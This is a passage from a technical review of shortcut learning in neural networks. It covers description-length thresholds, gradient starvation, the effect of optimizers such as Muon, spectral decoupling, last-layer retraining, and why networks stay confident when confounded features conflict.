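where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors require. An ideal learner uses the rule with the lowest total. With a simple rule $s$ and a complicated but more accurate rule $c$, it switches to the complicated one when

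$$N > \frac{L(c) - L(s)}{D(s) - D(c)}$$

Suppose the complicated rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and makes no errors. If the simple rule is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the complicated rule gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. That threshold rises to about 12,400 examples if the simple rule is right 99% of the time, and to about 88,000 if it is right 99.9% of the time.

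The paper tests the theory on coloured handwritten digits, which networks must classify as 5 or greater, or less than 5. In one version, the digit's shape always indicates the right label and its colour does so 75% of the time. Small fully connected networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the real networks switched gradually, while the ideal learner switches all at once.

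When two features are completely confounded, $D(s)$ and $D(c)$ are both zero. The complicated rule still takes 1,000 more bits to describe, and it saves no bits on the labels, however many there are. An ideal learner of this kind would therefore never switch to the intended concept if that concept were the more complicated one.

If a network can't extract the complicated feature perfectly, more data increases the simple feature's advantage. GoogLeNet could not learn the vehicles perfectly in Shah and colleagues' collages, so each additional collage would add to the penalty for relying on the vehicle.

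Real training can depart from this ideal because the amount of data also affects how quickly a network learns. With a fixed number of training steps, Paren's transformers learned some parity functions better from 8,000 examples than from 80,000. Extra data could therefore change which concept a network learns by making one feature slower to learn, regardless of which concept the labels support.

### The optimizer also affects the choice

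The definitions so far depend on the function, the data or the architecture. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) kept all three fixed and changed the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. It compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each update from a small random batch of examples, with Muon, a newer and faster optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model.

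An ordinary gradient update moves the weights furthest in the directions where the gradient is strongest. Muon rescales the update for each weight matrix so that the weights move about equally far in every direction the gradient contains. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones later. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate, so it finishes the weakest first.

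Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding one lit pixel to each image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so the two features were completely confounded. In some test images, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network's predictions on these images matched the digit more often than the pixel after training with SGD, but matched the pixel more often after training with Muon on the same training set. The SGD network's predictions still matched the digit more often after training for ten times as long. Linear decoders could read both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features but weighted them differently.

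The researchers also varied the brightness of the pixel and tested the networks on digits without it. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns both together. Muon therefore relies on a faint pixel more than SGD does, and on a bright one less. These are peak accuracies during training, and a developer who had only confounded images couldn't tell when to stop to get them.

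Description length doesn't easily explain this result. A rule that checks which of ten pixels is lit is much shorter than any rule for reading handwriting, but SGD relied more on the handwriting. Making the pixel brighter strengthens the feature without lengthening the rule or adding pieces to the decision boundary. A handwritten digit covers many pixels, so it can be a strong feature even though it is complicated, which fits Hermann and colleagues' result for objects of different sizes.

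The lit pixel is an artificial example, so Paren could still be right that the definitions usually agree in practice. But some real shortcuts resemble it, such as the metal token on the hospital X-rays, which is also small and could be captured by a short rule. Whether a network uses such a token may depend on the token's brightness and the optimizer.

### Does simplicity explain the choice?

The claim that networks choose the simplest feature is circular if "simple" only means "whatever the network ends up using". To explain the choice, researchers need to measure simplicity independently of what the network learns, then use that measure to predict which feature it will use when several fit the training data.

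Several of the measurements meet this condition. The number of cuts in a slab is a property of the data alone. Hermann and Lampinen measured decoding before training began. Scimeca and colleagues counted parameters using labels that followed a single cue, then compared the results with networks' behavior when the cues were confounded. The strongest evidence comes from changing simplicity directly, as Dragutinović and colleagues did by brightening the pixel and Mingard and colleagues did by widening the initial weights.

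The measurements differ in how much they explain. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* estimates the description length of a feature by shuffling all the others and training networks on more and more examples. The estimate is the total extra loss before the network has learned the feature, so a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. This definition isn't circular, because how quickly a network learns each feature on its own could have turned out not to predict which one it uses when both are present. But it doesn't explain why the network learns colour faster than shape. The number of cuts and the strength of a feature explain more of this, but they apply to fewer kinds of data.

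In the Muon experiment, the preferred feature changed although the data and architecture stayed the same, so a complete explanation must also account for the optimizer. The compression estimate allows for this because it depends on the whole training procedure. One test would be to compute the estimate separately for the digit and the pixel, under SGD and under Muon, at several levels of brightness. If simplicity in this sense explains the network's choice, the feature with the lower estimate should change from the digit to the pixel under the same conditions in which the network's preference does.

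## How learning stops once one feature is enough

Networks tend to learn the simpler or more available feature first. Training usually continues long after that feature fits the data, so the order of learning does not by itself explain why the other feature remains poorly learned. Much of the explanation is gradient starvation, in which one feature loses training signal because another already classifies the examples correctly.

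### How the training signal shrinks

In the two-weight network from the introduction, each image changes a weight in proportion to the strength of that weight's feature in the image, multiplied by the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 at the start, when the logit gap is zero, 0.018 at a gap of 4, and less than 0.0001 at a gap of 10. The same probability scales the changes to both weights, whichever feature produced the gap. So once the network uses colour to classify an image confidently, that image has almost no effect on the shape weight either.

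Suppose again that colour is encoded as +3 or −3 and shape as +1 or −1. The table compares this network with one trained for the same number of steps on grey shapes, where colour gives no information.

| Logit gap on a red circle | Probability of the wrong label | Shape weight | Shape weight after equal training on grey shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1.0 | 7.7 |

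The shape weight keeps growing, but a gap of 10 takes about 380 times as many steps to reach as a gap of 4. Colour still supplies nine-tenths of the gap at the end, so the network sorts red squares by colour no matter how long it trains.

A slow feature has a further disadvantage in a network with a hidden layer. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) showed in a simplified case that a logit grows at a rate proportional to its current size times the probability of the wrong label. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If a fast feature has already pushed the probability of the wrong label close to zero, a slow feature may never get past its slow start.

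The same paper introduced the term "gradient starvation", in a theorem about how often features occur. Every example of one class contains a common feature, and a share $r$ of them also contain a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Under restrictive assumptions about the data and the initial weights, its confidence on an input with only the rare feature is then at most

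$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\right)^{r}}$$

If training stops at 99.99% confidence and 10% of the examples contain the rare feature, this limit is 72%. If only 1% contain it, the limit is 52%, barely above chance. But if the two features always occur together, $r$ is 1 and the limit is 99.99%, so the theorem rules nothing out. Both features are equally common in a completely confounded dataset, so starvation has to come from a difference in strength or difficulty.

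Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs, with every dog picture brightened and every cat picture darkened. It correctly classified all the test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They concluded that learning to use brightness had kept the network from learning other features. The accuracy figure alone can't confirm this, because the network could have learned to recognise cats and still relied more heavily on brightness.

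### A definition based on strength

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) defines the effect in terms of feature strength. The paper analyses very wide networks whose output depends almost linearly on the weights during training, an approximation called the neural tangent kernel regime. For each training example, it takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to every weight and multiplies it by the example's label, +1 or −1. These gradients form a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into independent directions. Each direction counts as a feature, and feature $j$ has strength $s_j$.

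The network's response to a feature, $z_j$, adds up its outputs on all the examples, each multiplied by the label and by the amount of the feature in that example. If $z_j^*$ is the response at the end of training, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

This means that making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$.

A stronger feature provably starves a weaker one in a linearised network with two classes and two features, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The proof assumes that each feature belongs mainly to its own group of examples but also appears slightly in the other. Without that overlap, the two features would not affect each other.

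Under complete confounding, by contrast, every example contains both features. In the two-weight network, every row of the matrix is (3, 1), so the decomposition yields only one feature, a fixed blend of colour and shape. The theorem therefore can't describe competition between colour and shape. Real images vary in how strongly they show each, so the decomposition yields more directions, but these need not match anything a person would name.

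Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed the crescents, using both the horizontal and the vertical position of a point. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now learned an almost straight boundary that depended only on horizontal position and passed very close to some of the points. Horizontal position alone was enough to make the loss negligible, which left almost no gradient for learning to use vertical position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimizer and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

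### Spectral decoupling

The same group proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. For an example with label $y$ (+1 or −1) and logit $\hat{y}$, the loss becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-y\hat{y}}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\hat{y}^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Partway through training, a network can reduce its loss on a difficult example by relying more on a feature it has already learned or by learning another one. Relying more on the old feature also raises the logits of examples it already classifies well, which the penalty makes costly. Learning another feature can improve the difficult example without this cost.

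In the linearised analysis, the penalty removes the interaction between features, and every training example settles at the same finite logit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that logit is about 1.6, and the probability of the wrong label stays near 0.16 instead of falling towards zero. If some circles are bright red and others are pale, a network that used only colour would put the bright ones above that logit and the pale ones below it. It can get closer for both by also using shape.

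When every image has equally strong colour, however, the penalty does not shift the network's reliance from colour to shape. In the two-weight network, the penalty's gradient changes the colour and shape weights in the same 3-to-1 ratio as the cross-entropy gradient, so colour still supplies nine-tenths of the logit gap. The network still labels a red square A, though with a probability of 79% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Two functions with the same outputs on the training images have the same penalty, so the penalty itself can't favour the intended concept, though it can change which function gradient descent reaches.

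Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only the digit's shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits.

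The penalty weakened the network's response to colour but did not remove it. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colour, both networks still followed colour, but the one trained with spectral decoupling was less confident. Its response to shape could therefore outweigh its response to colour when both were present.

In a second test, which involved classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on blond men from 40% to 83%. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. The researchers used test data to choose the settings for the digit experiment. The results show that the penalty can help a network learn a neglected feature, but not that it would help under complete confounding, because both datasets included exceptions to the shortcut.

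### The XOR proof

The theorems above require linearised networks or very restricted data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, with both layers trained by SGD on new examples at every step. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The intended concept is XOR ("exclusive or"), so the label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction $q$ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

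The shortcut, the third number, predicts the label by itself, so the gradient immediately increases the network's reliance on it. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label alone, so XOR produces little gradient until some hidden units have begun to combine them. In the proof, the weights for both features can grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut's initial boost is about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large.

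The shortcut soon classifies most examples correctly, so the network assigns less probability to the wrong label on those examples. This slows the growth of the shortcut and almost stops that of XOR. As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of the analysed run approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the rest. The run uses about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

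The theorem allows any $q$ above zero that is much smaller than $1/\log d$, including values so small that a whole training run would probably contain no exceptions. It therefore covers effectively complete confounding, unlike the theorem on linearised networks.

The proof covers only a set number of training steps, so it shows that the network learns the shortcut first but leaves open whether it learns XOR later. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 inputs and a fixed share of exceptions. When exceptions were common enough, several hidden units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network kept the shortcut but eventually classified both kinds of input correctly, using separate groups of units for the two features.

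They explain this with simplified equations for a single hidden unit. A network that follows the shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, so those examples keep producing a large gradient against it. The shortcut stops growing when this gradient balances the one from the ordinary examples. XOR then grows exponentially, at a rate of

$$2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

The rate is about 0.40 if 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are. Without exceptions, there is no gradient against the shortcut and no balance point. If $q$ is zero, the same equations predict that XOR grows roughly as the square root of training time instead of exponentially. The equations leave out smaller terms and interactions between units, so they don't show whether a real network would ever learn XOR from completely confounded data.

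The proof also applies only to two-layer networks, inputs made of +1s and −1s, and one shortcut competing with one intended feature.

### How exceptions keep learning going

A few exceptions can dominate the gradient late in training. In the introduction's example, ten of the 1,000 training images are red squares labelled B. If the colour rule gives every image a logit gap of 10, the network gives the wrong label a probability of almost 1 on each of these exceptions and 0.000045 on every other image. The ten exceptions then produce more than 99% of the gradient.

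In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measured how the number of exceptions affects the learning of the intended feature. They built inputs from two yes-or-no functions, the intended one, which always gave the label, and a simpler one, which usually matched it. As in the XOR simulations, the network always had new examples to train on. The simpler function slowed the learning of the intended one, even when the two were almost equally complicated. The delay changed little as the simpler function matched the label more often, until the match rate passed a threshold and the delay grew sharply. Even when the simpler function matched the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the intended function perfectly.

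Qiu and colleagues also found that networks often learn the two features in separate groups of hidden units and keep the simpler one after learning the other. But networks do not always learn the features in two distinct stages. With staircase functions, which can be learned one term at a time, the network made progress on both features at once. This is a problem for repair methods that stop training early, when the network is supposed to have learned only the shortcut.

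Something similar happens with photographs. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they showed it pictures of land birds on land, then the bird alone and the background alone. The logits for the background levelled off much sooner than those for the bird.

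They also proved, for a linearised network, that the shortcut dominates early training when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. If 95% match, the shortcut must be more than 1.11 times as strong. Under complete confounding, any advantage in strength is enough.

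### Unlearned or merely unused

The main objection to this account is that networks often learn the neglected feature but give it too little weight in the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on a version of Waterbirds whose training images always paired waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. The network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background was 38.4%, so it relied heavily on the background. When they replaced the background with plain grey, its lowest accuracy on either type of bird was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

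The logit for a full picture was roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore responded to the bird, but the background could outweigh that response. The two-weight network likewise adds a small contribution from shape to a large one from colour.

However, the Waterbirds networks began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. They could already extract bird features before they were trained on the confounded pictures, so the result does not show that a network can learn such features from completely confounded data.

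To test a network without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used collages like those of Shah and colleagues, with a 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the two halves were perfectly correlated in training, ResNet-20 got 0% accuracy on the worst combination. They then froze the network and trained a new last layer on collages in which the halves varied independently and the labels followed the bottom half. The new layer could classify the bottom half if the frozen layers contained enough information about it.

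A network could score highly on this test without having learned the harder feature during training, because layers trained on digits may also carry useful information about other images. The researchers therefore trained control networks on the top digit alone, then fitted a new last layer to the full collages in the same way.

| Image in the bottom half | Control that trained only on the top digit | Network that trained on both halves |
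|---|---|---|
| Another handwritten digit (7 or 9) | 92.5% | About 99% |
| Clothing (coat or dress) | 92.1% | Similar to control |
| Vehicle (car or truck) | 61.4% | Similar to control |

Only the digit collages provide clear evidence that the network learned about the bottom half from confounded training. The clothing was easy to classify from the frozen layers, but no easier than from layers that had never trained on clothing. The frozen layers contained little usable information about the vehicles. When 1% or 5% of the training collages were exceptions, the networks outperformed the controls on all three datasets.

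Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network to sort coloured digits into five classes. When colour and class matched perfectly in training, accuracy on the worst combination of colour and class was 0%, but a new last layer raised it to 77.3%. A network trained without the correlation scored 94.5%. Some of the recovered information may have come from the architecture rather than training. In earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen, a linear decoder applied to an untrained AlexNet identified large letters made of smaller letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training on confounded features sometimes weakened such information.

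The objection therefore holds best for pretrained networks, features of similar difficulty, and data with some exceptions, where the neglected feature is often present but underused. When a network starts from random weights, one feature is much harder than the other, and the data has no exceptions, the harder feature can remain largely unlearned, as in the XOR proof. LaBonte and Muthukumar regard the separate groups of units in their simulations as support for last-layer retraining, but those groups appeared only when the data had enough exceptions.

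Even when the feature is present, last-layer retraining needs labelled examples in which the two features conflict, and a completely confounded dataset contains none. Some studies seemed to weaken this requirement by reporting gains from held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause of these gains in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that the held-out images helped because the network had not compressed them into tight clusters, as it might have done with its training images.

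The gains from retraining on held-out data came mainly from a better balance between common and rare combinations of features. When the held-out set had the same balance as the training set and the researchers did not reweight it, retraining did no better than standard training. Automatic feature reweighting, one of the methods they studied, appears to avoid the need for balanced data by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the original network does badly. In practice, this gives exceptions more influence, so the method has nothing to emphasise in a held-out set of only red circles and blue squares.

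## Why confidence stays high when the features conflict

A network that relies mainly on colour may still respond slightly to shape, so a red square could lower its confidence. But the softmax probability depends only on the gap between the logits, not on how many concepts fit the training data. The network also adds up the evidence before it computes the probability, so 9 points for A and 1 for B give the same confidence as 8 points for A and none for B.

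### The linear case

The two-weight network receives colour as $+c$ or $-c$ and shape as $+s$ or $-s$, so a red circle is $(c, s)$ and a blue square is $(-c, -s)$. If $y$ is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, every training input is $y(c, s)$.

For each training image, gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\eta\,(1-p_y)\,y \cdot y(c,s) = \eta\,(1-p_y)\,(c,s)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $1-p_y$ is again the probability of the wrong label. The label cancels out because $y^2 = 1$, so red circles and blue squares both move the weights in the direction $(c, s)$. Weights that start at zero therefore always equal $k(c, s)$, where $k$ grows during training. The logit gap is

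$$k(c^2+s^2) \text{ on a red circle} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k(c^2-s^2) \text{ on a red square.}$$

With $c = 3$, $s = 1$ and $k = 1$, these gaps are 10 and 8, so the probability of A is 99.995% in the first case and 99.97% in the second. The conflict reduces the gap by a fifth but lowers A's probability by only about 0.03 percentage points, because the softmax function is almost flat at large gaps.

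The red square's gap is always the same fraction of the red circle's gap, because $k$ cancels out of the ratio. Unless the two features are equally strong, the red square's gap therefore grows with the red circle's, and the model becomes more confident about the red square too.

| Strength of colour relative to shape | Confidence on a red square when the red circle's gap is 4 | When it is 10 | When it is 20 |
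|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 59% | 72% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 97.9% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 92% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 | 96% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |

High confidence on the red square therefore requires an imbalance between the features, but a small imbalance will do if training runs long enough. Even the 50% in the first row is hard to interpret, because the network would also output 50% for a blank image with neither colour nor shape.

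Random initial weights can also create an imbalance. Suppose colour and shape both have strength 1, but the colour weight starts at 0.5 and the shape weight at −0.5. Training adds equal amounts to both weights, so the difference between them stays at 1. This difference is the logit gap on a red square, so the network classifies the square as A with 73% confidence however long it trains. The training examples neither support nor correct this preference.

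### Why the logits keep growing

Training data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. In a linear network, doubling those weights doubles every logit gap and lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any predictions. The loss can always go lower, so no finite weights minimise it.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved how the weights of a linear classifier grow in this situation. After $t$ steps of gradient descent they are

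$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the max-margin solution, the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a gap of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. The remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, if it grows at all.

For the coloured shapes, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is $(c, s)/(c^2+s^2)$, or (0.3, 0.1) with the strengths above. Training for ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap on a red circle and 1.8 on a red square. The probability of B for a red square shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.8}$, although the network gets no information about red squares.

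The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularization. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the size of the weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in its remaining mistakes. *Position* (2026) notes that later work extended the max-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number.

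In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small fully connected networks and a one-layer transformer on tasks such as modular addition, without weight decay. After training accuracy reached 100%, the gradient updates aligned strongly with a direction that scales up the logits without changing the predictions. In the two-weight network, every update has this effect when training starts from zero.

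Rounding eventually limits the growth. Once the gap reaches about 16 in the 32-bit format that Prieto and colleagues used, the computer rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 100%, and the example no longer increases that class's logit. By that point the two-weight network would be over 99.999% confident about a red square.

Fast logit growth can help when the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* argues that large learning rates make the logits grow quickly, so a network that follows the shortcut soon makes very confident mistakes on the exceptions. Those mistakes then dominate the loss and push the network away from the shortcut. In the paper's experiments, networks did better on test data without the correlation when the exceptions had at some point made up a larger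 share of the training loss. Under complete confounding, the training data contain no red squares, so a confident mistake on one never enters the loss and training cannot correct it.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Stopping training early keeps the logits from growing too far. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers with at least as many weights as examples, trained on partly random labels. They proved that if gradient descent stops at the right time, the classifier's probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. If it runs to convergence, a calibration error remains. Choosing the right time requires knowing the true weights, so the proof doesn't provide a stopping rule that can be used in practice.

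The benefit comes from not fitting random labels, and the coloured shapes have no random labels. Every red circle is an A, so the correct confidence for a red circle is 100%. The correct confidence for a red square depends on what the person who labelled the images meant by the labels.

Wu and colleagues also proved that early stopping resembles weight decay, in that the weights from the two methods differ in direction by at most 45 degrees. In the two-weight network, the directions are identical when training starts from zero. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weights, but the best weights are still a multiple of $(c, s)$, because any departure from that direction adds to the penalty without reducing the loss. With colour three times as strong as shape, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives confidences of 99.5% on a red circle and 98.5% on a red square,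 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives 96.6% and 93.6%.

Both methods reduce confidence on ordinary images almost as much as on conflicting ones. Lowering confidence on the red square to 60% would also lower it to 62% on the red circle. Weight decay does help when the features have equal strengths but unequal initial weights, because it gradually removes the initial difference and brings confidence on the red square down to 50%.

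### Margins and cross-entropy

The margin of a training example is the logit gap in favour of its correct label. Cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that this favours shortcuts even when another feature predicts every label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 numbers each. One number always indicated the correct label. Another, ten times as large, did so 90% of the time, and the rest were noise.

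After 50,000 epochs, the training loss was about $10^{-9}$. On new examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't. It had used the shortcut to fit most training examples and noise to fit the exceptions.

The max-margin solution can favor the shortcut because it has the smallest weights that give every example an adequate margin. To produce a margin of 1, the strong shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, while the reliable feature needs a weight of 1. Using the shortcut and correcting the exceptions with many small noise weights can therefore require smaller weights overall. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature when the shortcut is strong enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise features.

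They propose making the margins equal. They designed losses that fall until an example's margin reaches a threshold and then rise, and they showed that spectral decoupling works similarly. A classifier that relies on the shortcut gives exceptions smaller margins than other examples, so training for equal margins discourages that reliance. In their linear problem, with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins must use only the reliable feature.

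The four losses raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 70.8% to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on the celebrity photographs. These results measure accuracy, not confidence, and both datasets contain exceptions.

When colour and shape are completely confounded, the colour rule and the shape rule can both give every training image the same margin, so equal margins no longer identify one feature. Limiting the margin then limits the network's confidence but does not change which feature it follows, as with spectral decoupling in the two-weight network. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a similar problem for other remedies, nearly all of which failed on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the link between bird and background.

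### Logits after scrambling

The two-weight network loses a fifth of its gap on a red square, but the networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* lost almost none of theirs. Shah and colleagues plotted the logits for examples of one class before and after scrambling all the complex features. The two distributions were essentially identical, both for the slab data and for the collages of digits and vehicles. Scrambling the simple feature instead mixed the logits of the two classes at random.

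The logits are stronger evidence than the AUC. Scrambling shape in the two-weight network would turn half the red circles into red squares and lower their gaps from 10 to 8, but the AUC would still be 1 because every red image would still rank above every blue one. The slab networks' logits did not change, which shows that these networks were no less certain. The paper's scrambling gives each example all its complex features from one other example, so in about half the cases all 49 slab features indicate the wrong class.

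Shah and colleagues concluded that methods that use a network's logits or probabilities to detect a change in the data may fail. They did not test any detectors, but their reasoning is sound for detectors that use only those outputs, because no threshold can separate the outputs if their distribution is the same before and after the change. A detector that examines the images could still work.

A modest drop in the logits would not necessarily reveal the conflict either, because ordinary images also vary. With weights of 3 and 1, a red circle whose colour has strength 2.3 instead of 3 has a gap of 7.9, slightly below the gap of 8 on a typical red square. We cannot tell from the output alone whether the colour is pale or the shape is wrong.

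Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that softmax confidence has modest success at identifying unfamiliar inputs. When it failed, it was mainly because the network's final layer represented unfamiliar inputs much like training inputs. A network that ignores shape would represent red squares and red circles similarly for the same reason.

### Measurements on images with conflicting cues

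The usual score for tests that set an object's shape against another object's texture ignores confidence. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match each cue. A network that chooses texture with 51% confidence every time scores zero, and so does one that chooses it with 99.9% confidence. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes a related criticism, that such tests show which cue wins a disagreement but not how much the network depends on each.

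Comparing logits would give more information than the shape-bias score, which would be zero whether shape contributed 0, 1 or 8. In the two-weight network, the logit gap is 9 + 1 = 10 when the features agree and 9 − 1 = 8 when they conflict, so half the difference between the two gaps is shape's contribution.

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) measured networks' confidence after training on a shortcut. They sorted handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes, coloured the training images to match the class, and tested the networks on ordinary images of zeros, which belonged to none of the classes. When the colour matched the class in at least 95% of the training images, individual networks typically gave one class nearly full confidence, though separately trained networks often chose different classes. Without the colour shortcut, confidence varied much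 more from image to image. The zeros lacked the coloured cue rather than contradicting it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a red square.

Natural photographs provide some evidence too. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) studied photographs that ImageNet classifiers confidently get wrong. In more than 90% of them, the texture differed from the one the classifier most associated with the true object. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, confidence was up to 40% lower when an object's usual texture was absent.

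Hoak and colleagues identified the texture in each photograph by comparing the classifier's output with its outputs on pure textures. An image that the classifier misread was therefore more likely to count as having the wrong texture, so the measured effect may be too large. The texture labels do carry information, since people shown four possible textures agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

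### Harmless conflicts

Shah and colleagues propose that a network should ideally have high confidence only if all predictive features agree. This rule would correctly give the red square low confidence, but taken literally, it would do the same to many easy inputs.

Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, describe a system that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain raises the estimate, but pain that gets worse with breathing and movement makes a heart attack much less likely. If the training data include diagnosed patients with both symptoms, the system can learn from the labels how to weigh them and be confident despite the conflict. Dejl and colleagues also found that, on average, 49% of the units in their fully connected networks took part in conflicts that some standard explanation methods miss.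 Lowering confidence for every internal conflict would probably make a large share of ordinary predictions less confident.

Similarly, a Waterbirds classifier that has learned from the exceptions that only the bird matters should be confident about a duck in a field, although the background usually predicts the other class.

The number of predictive features is a further problem. Suppose that 20 incidental features, such as the lighting or the camera angle, agree with the label throughout training, and each independently disagrees with it in 5% of later images. About 64% of those images would contain at least one conflict, so a network that followed the ideal would be unsure about most of them.

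Under a narrower rule, confidence should fall when features disagree and the training labels don't show how to resolve the conflict. This avoids the first two problems. The heart-attack system and the duck would keep their high confidence, but the red square would not. The rule would still produce some unnecessary doubt. If every red circle came from a camera that added a faint tint, the labels would fit "tinted" as well as "red" or "circle". Low confidence on an untinted red circle would be reasonable given those labels, even though the person who took the pictures would know that the tint was irrelevant.

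## Why calibration on held-out data cannot reveal the choice

A network can be almost certain about red squares, which it has never seen, and still be almost perfectly calibrated on held-out data, because those data contain no red squares.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p$$

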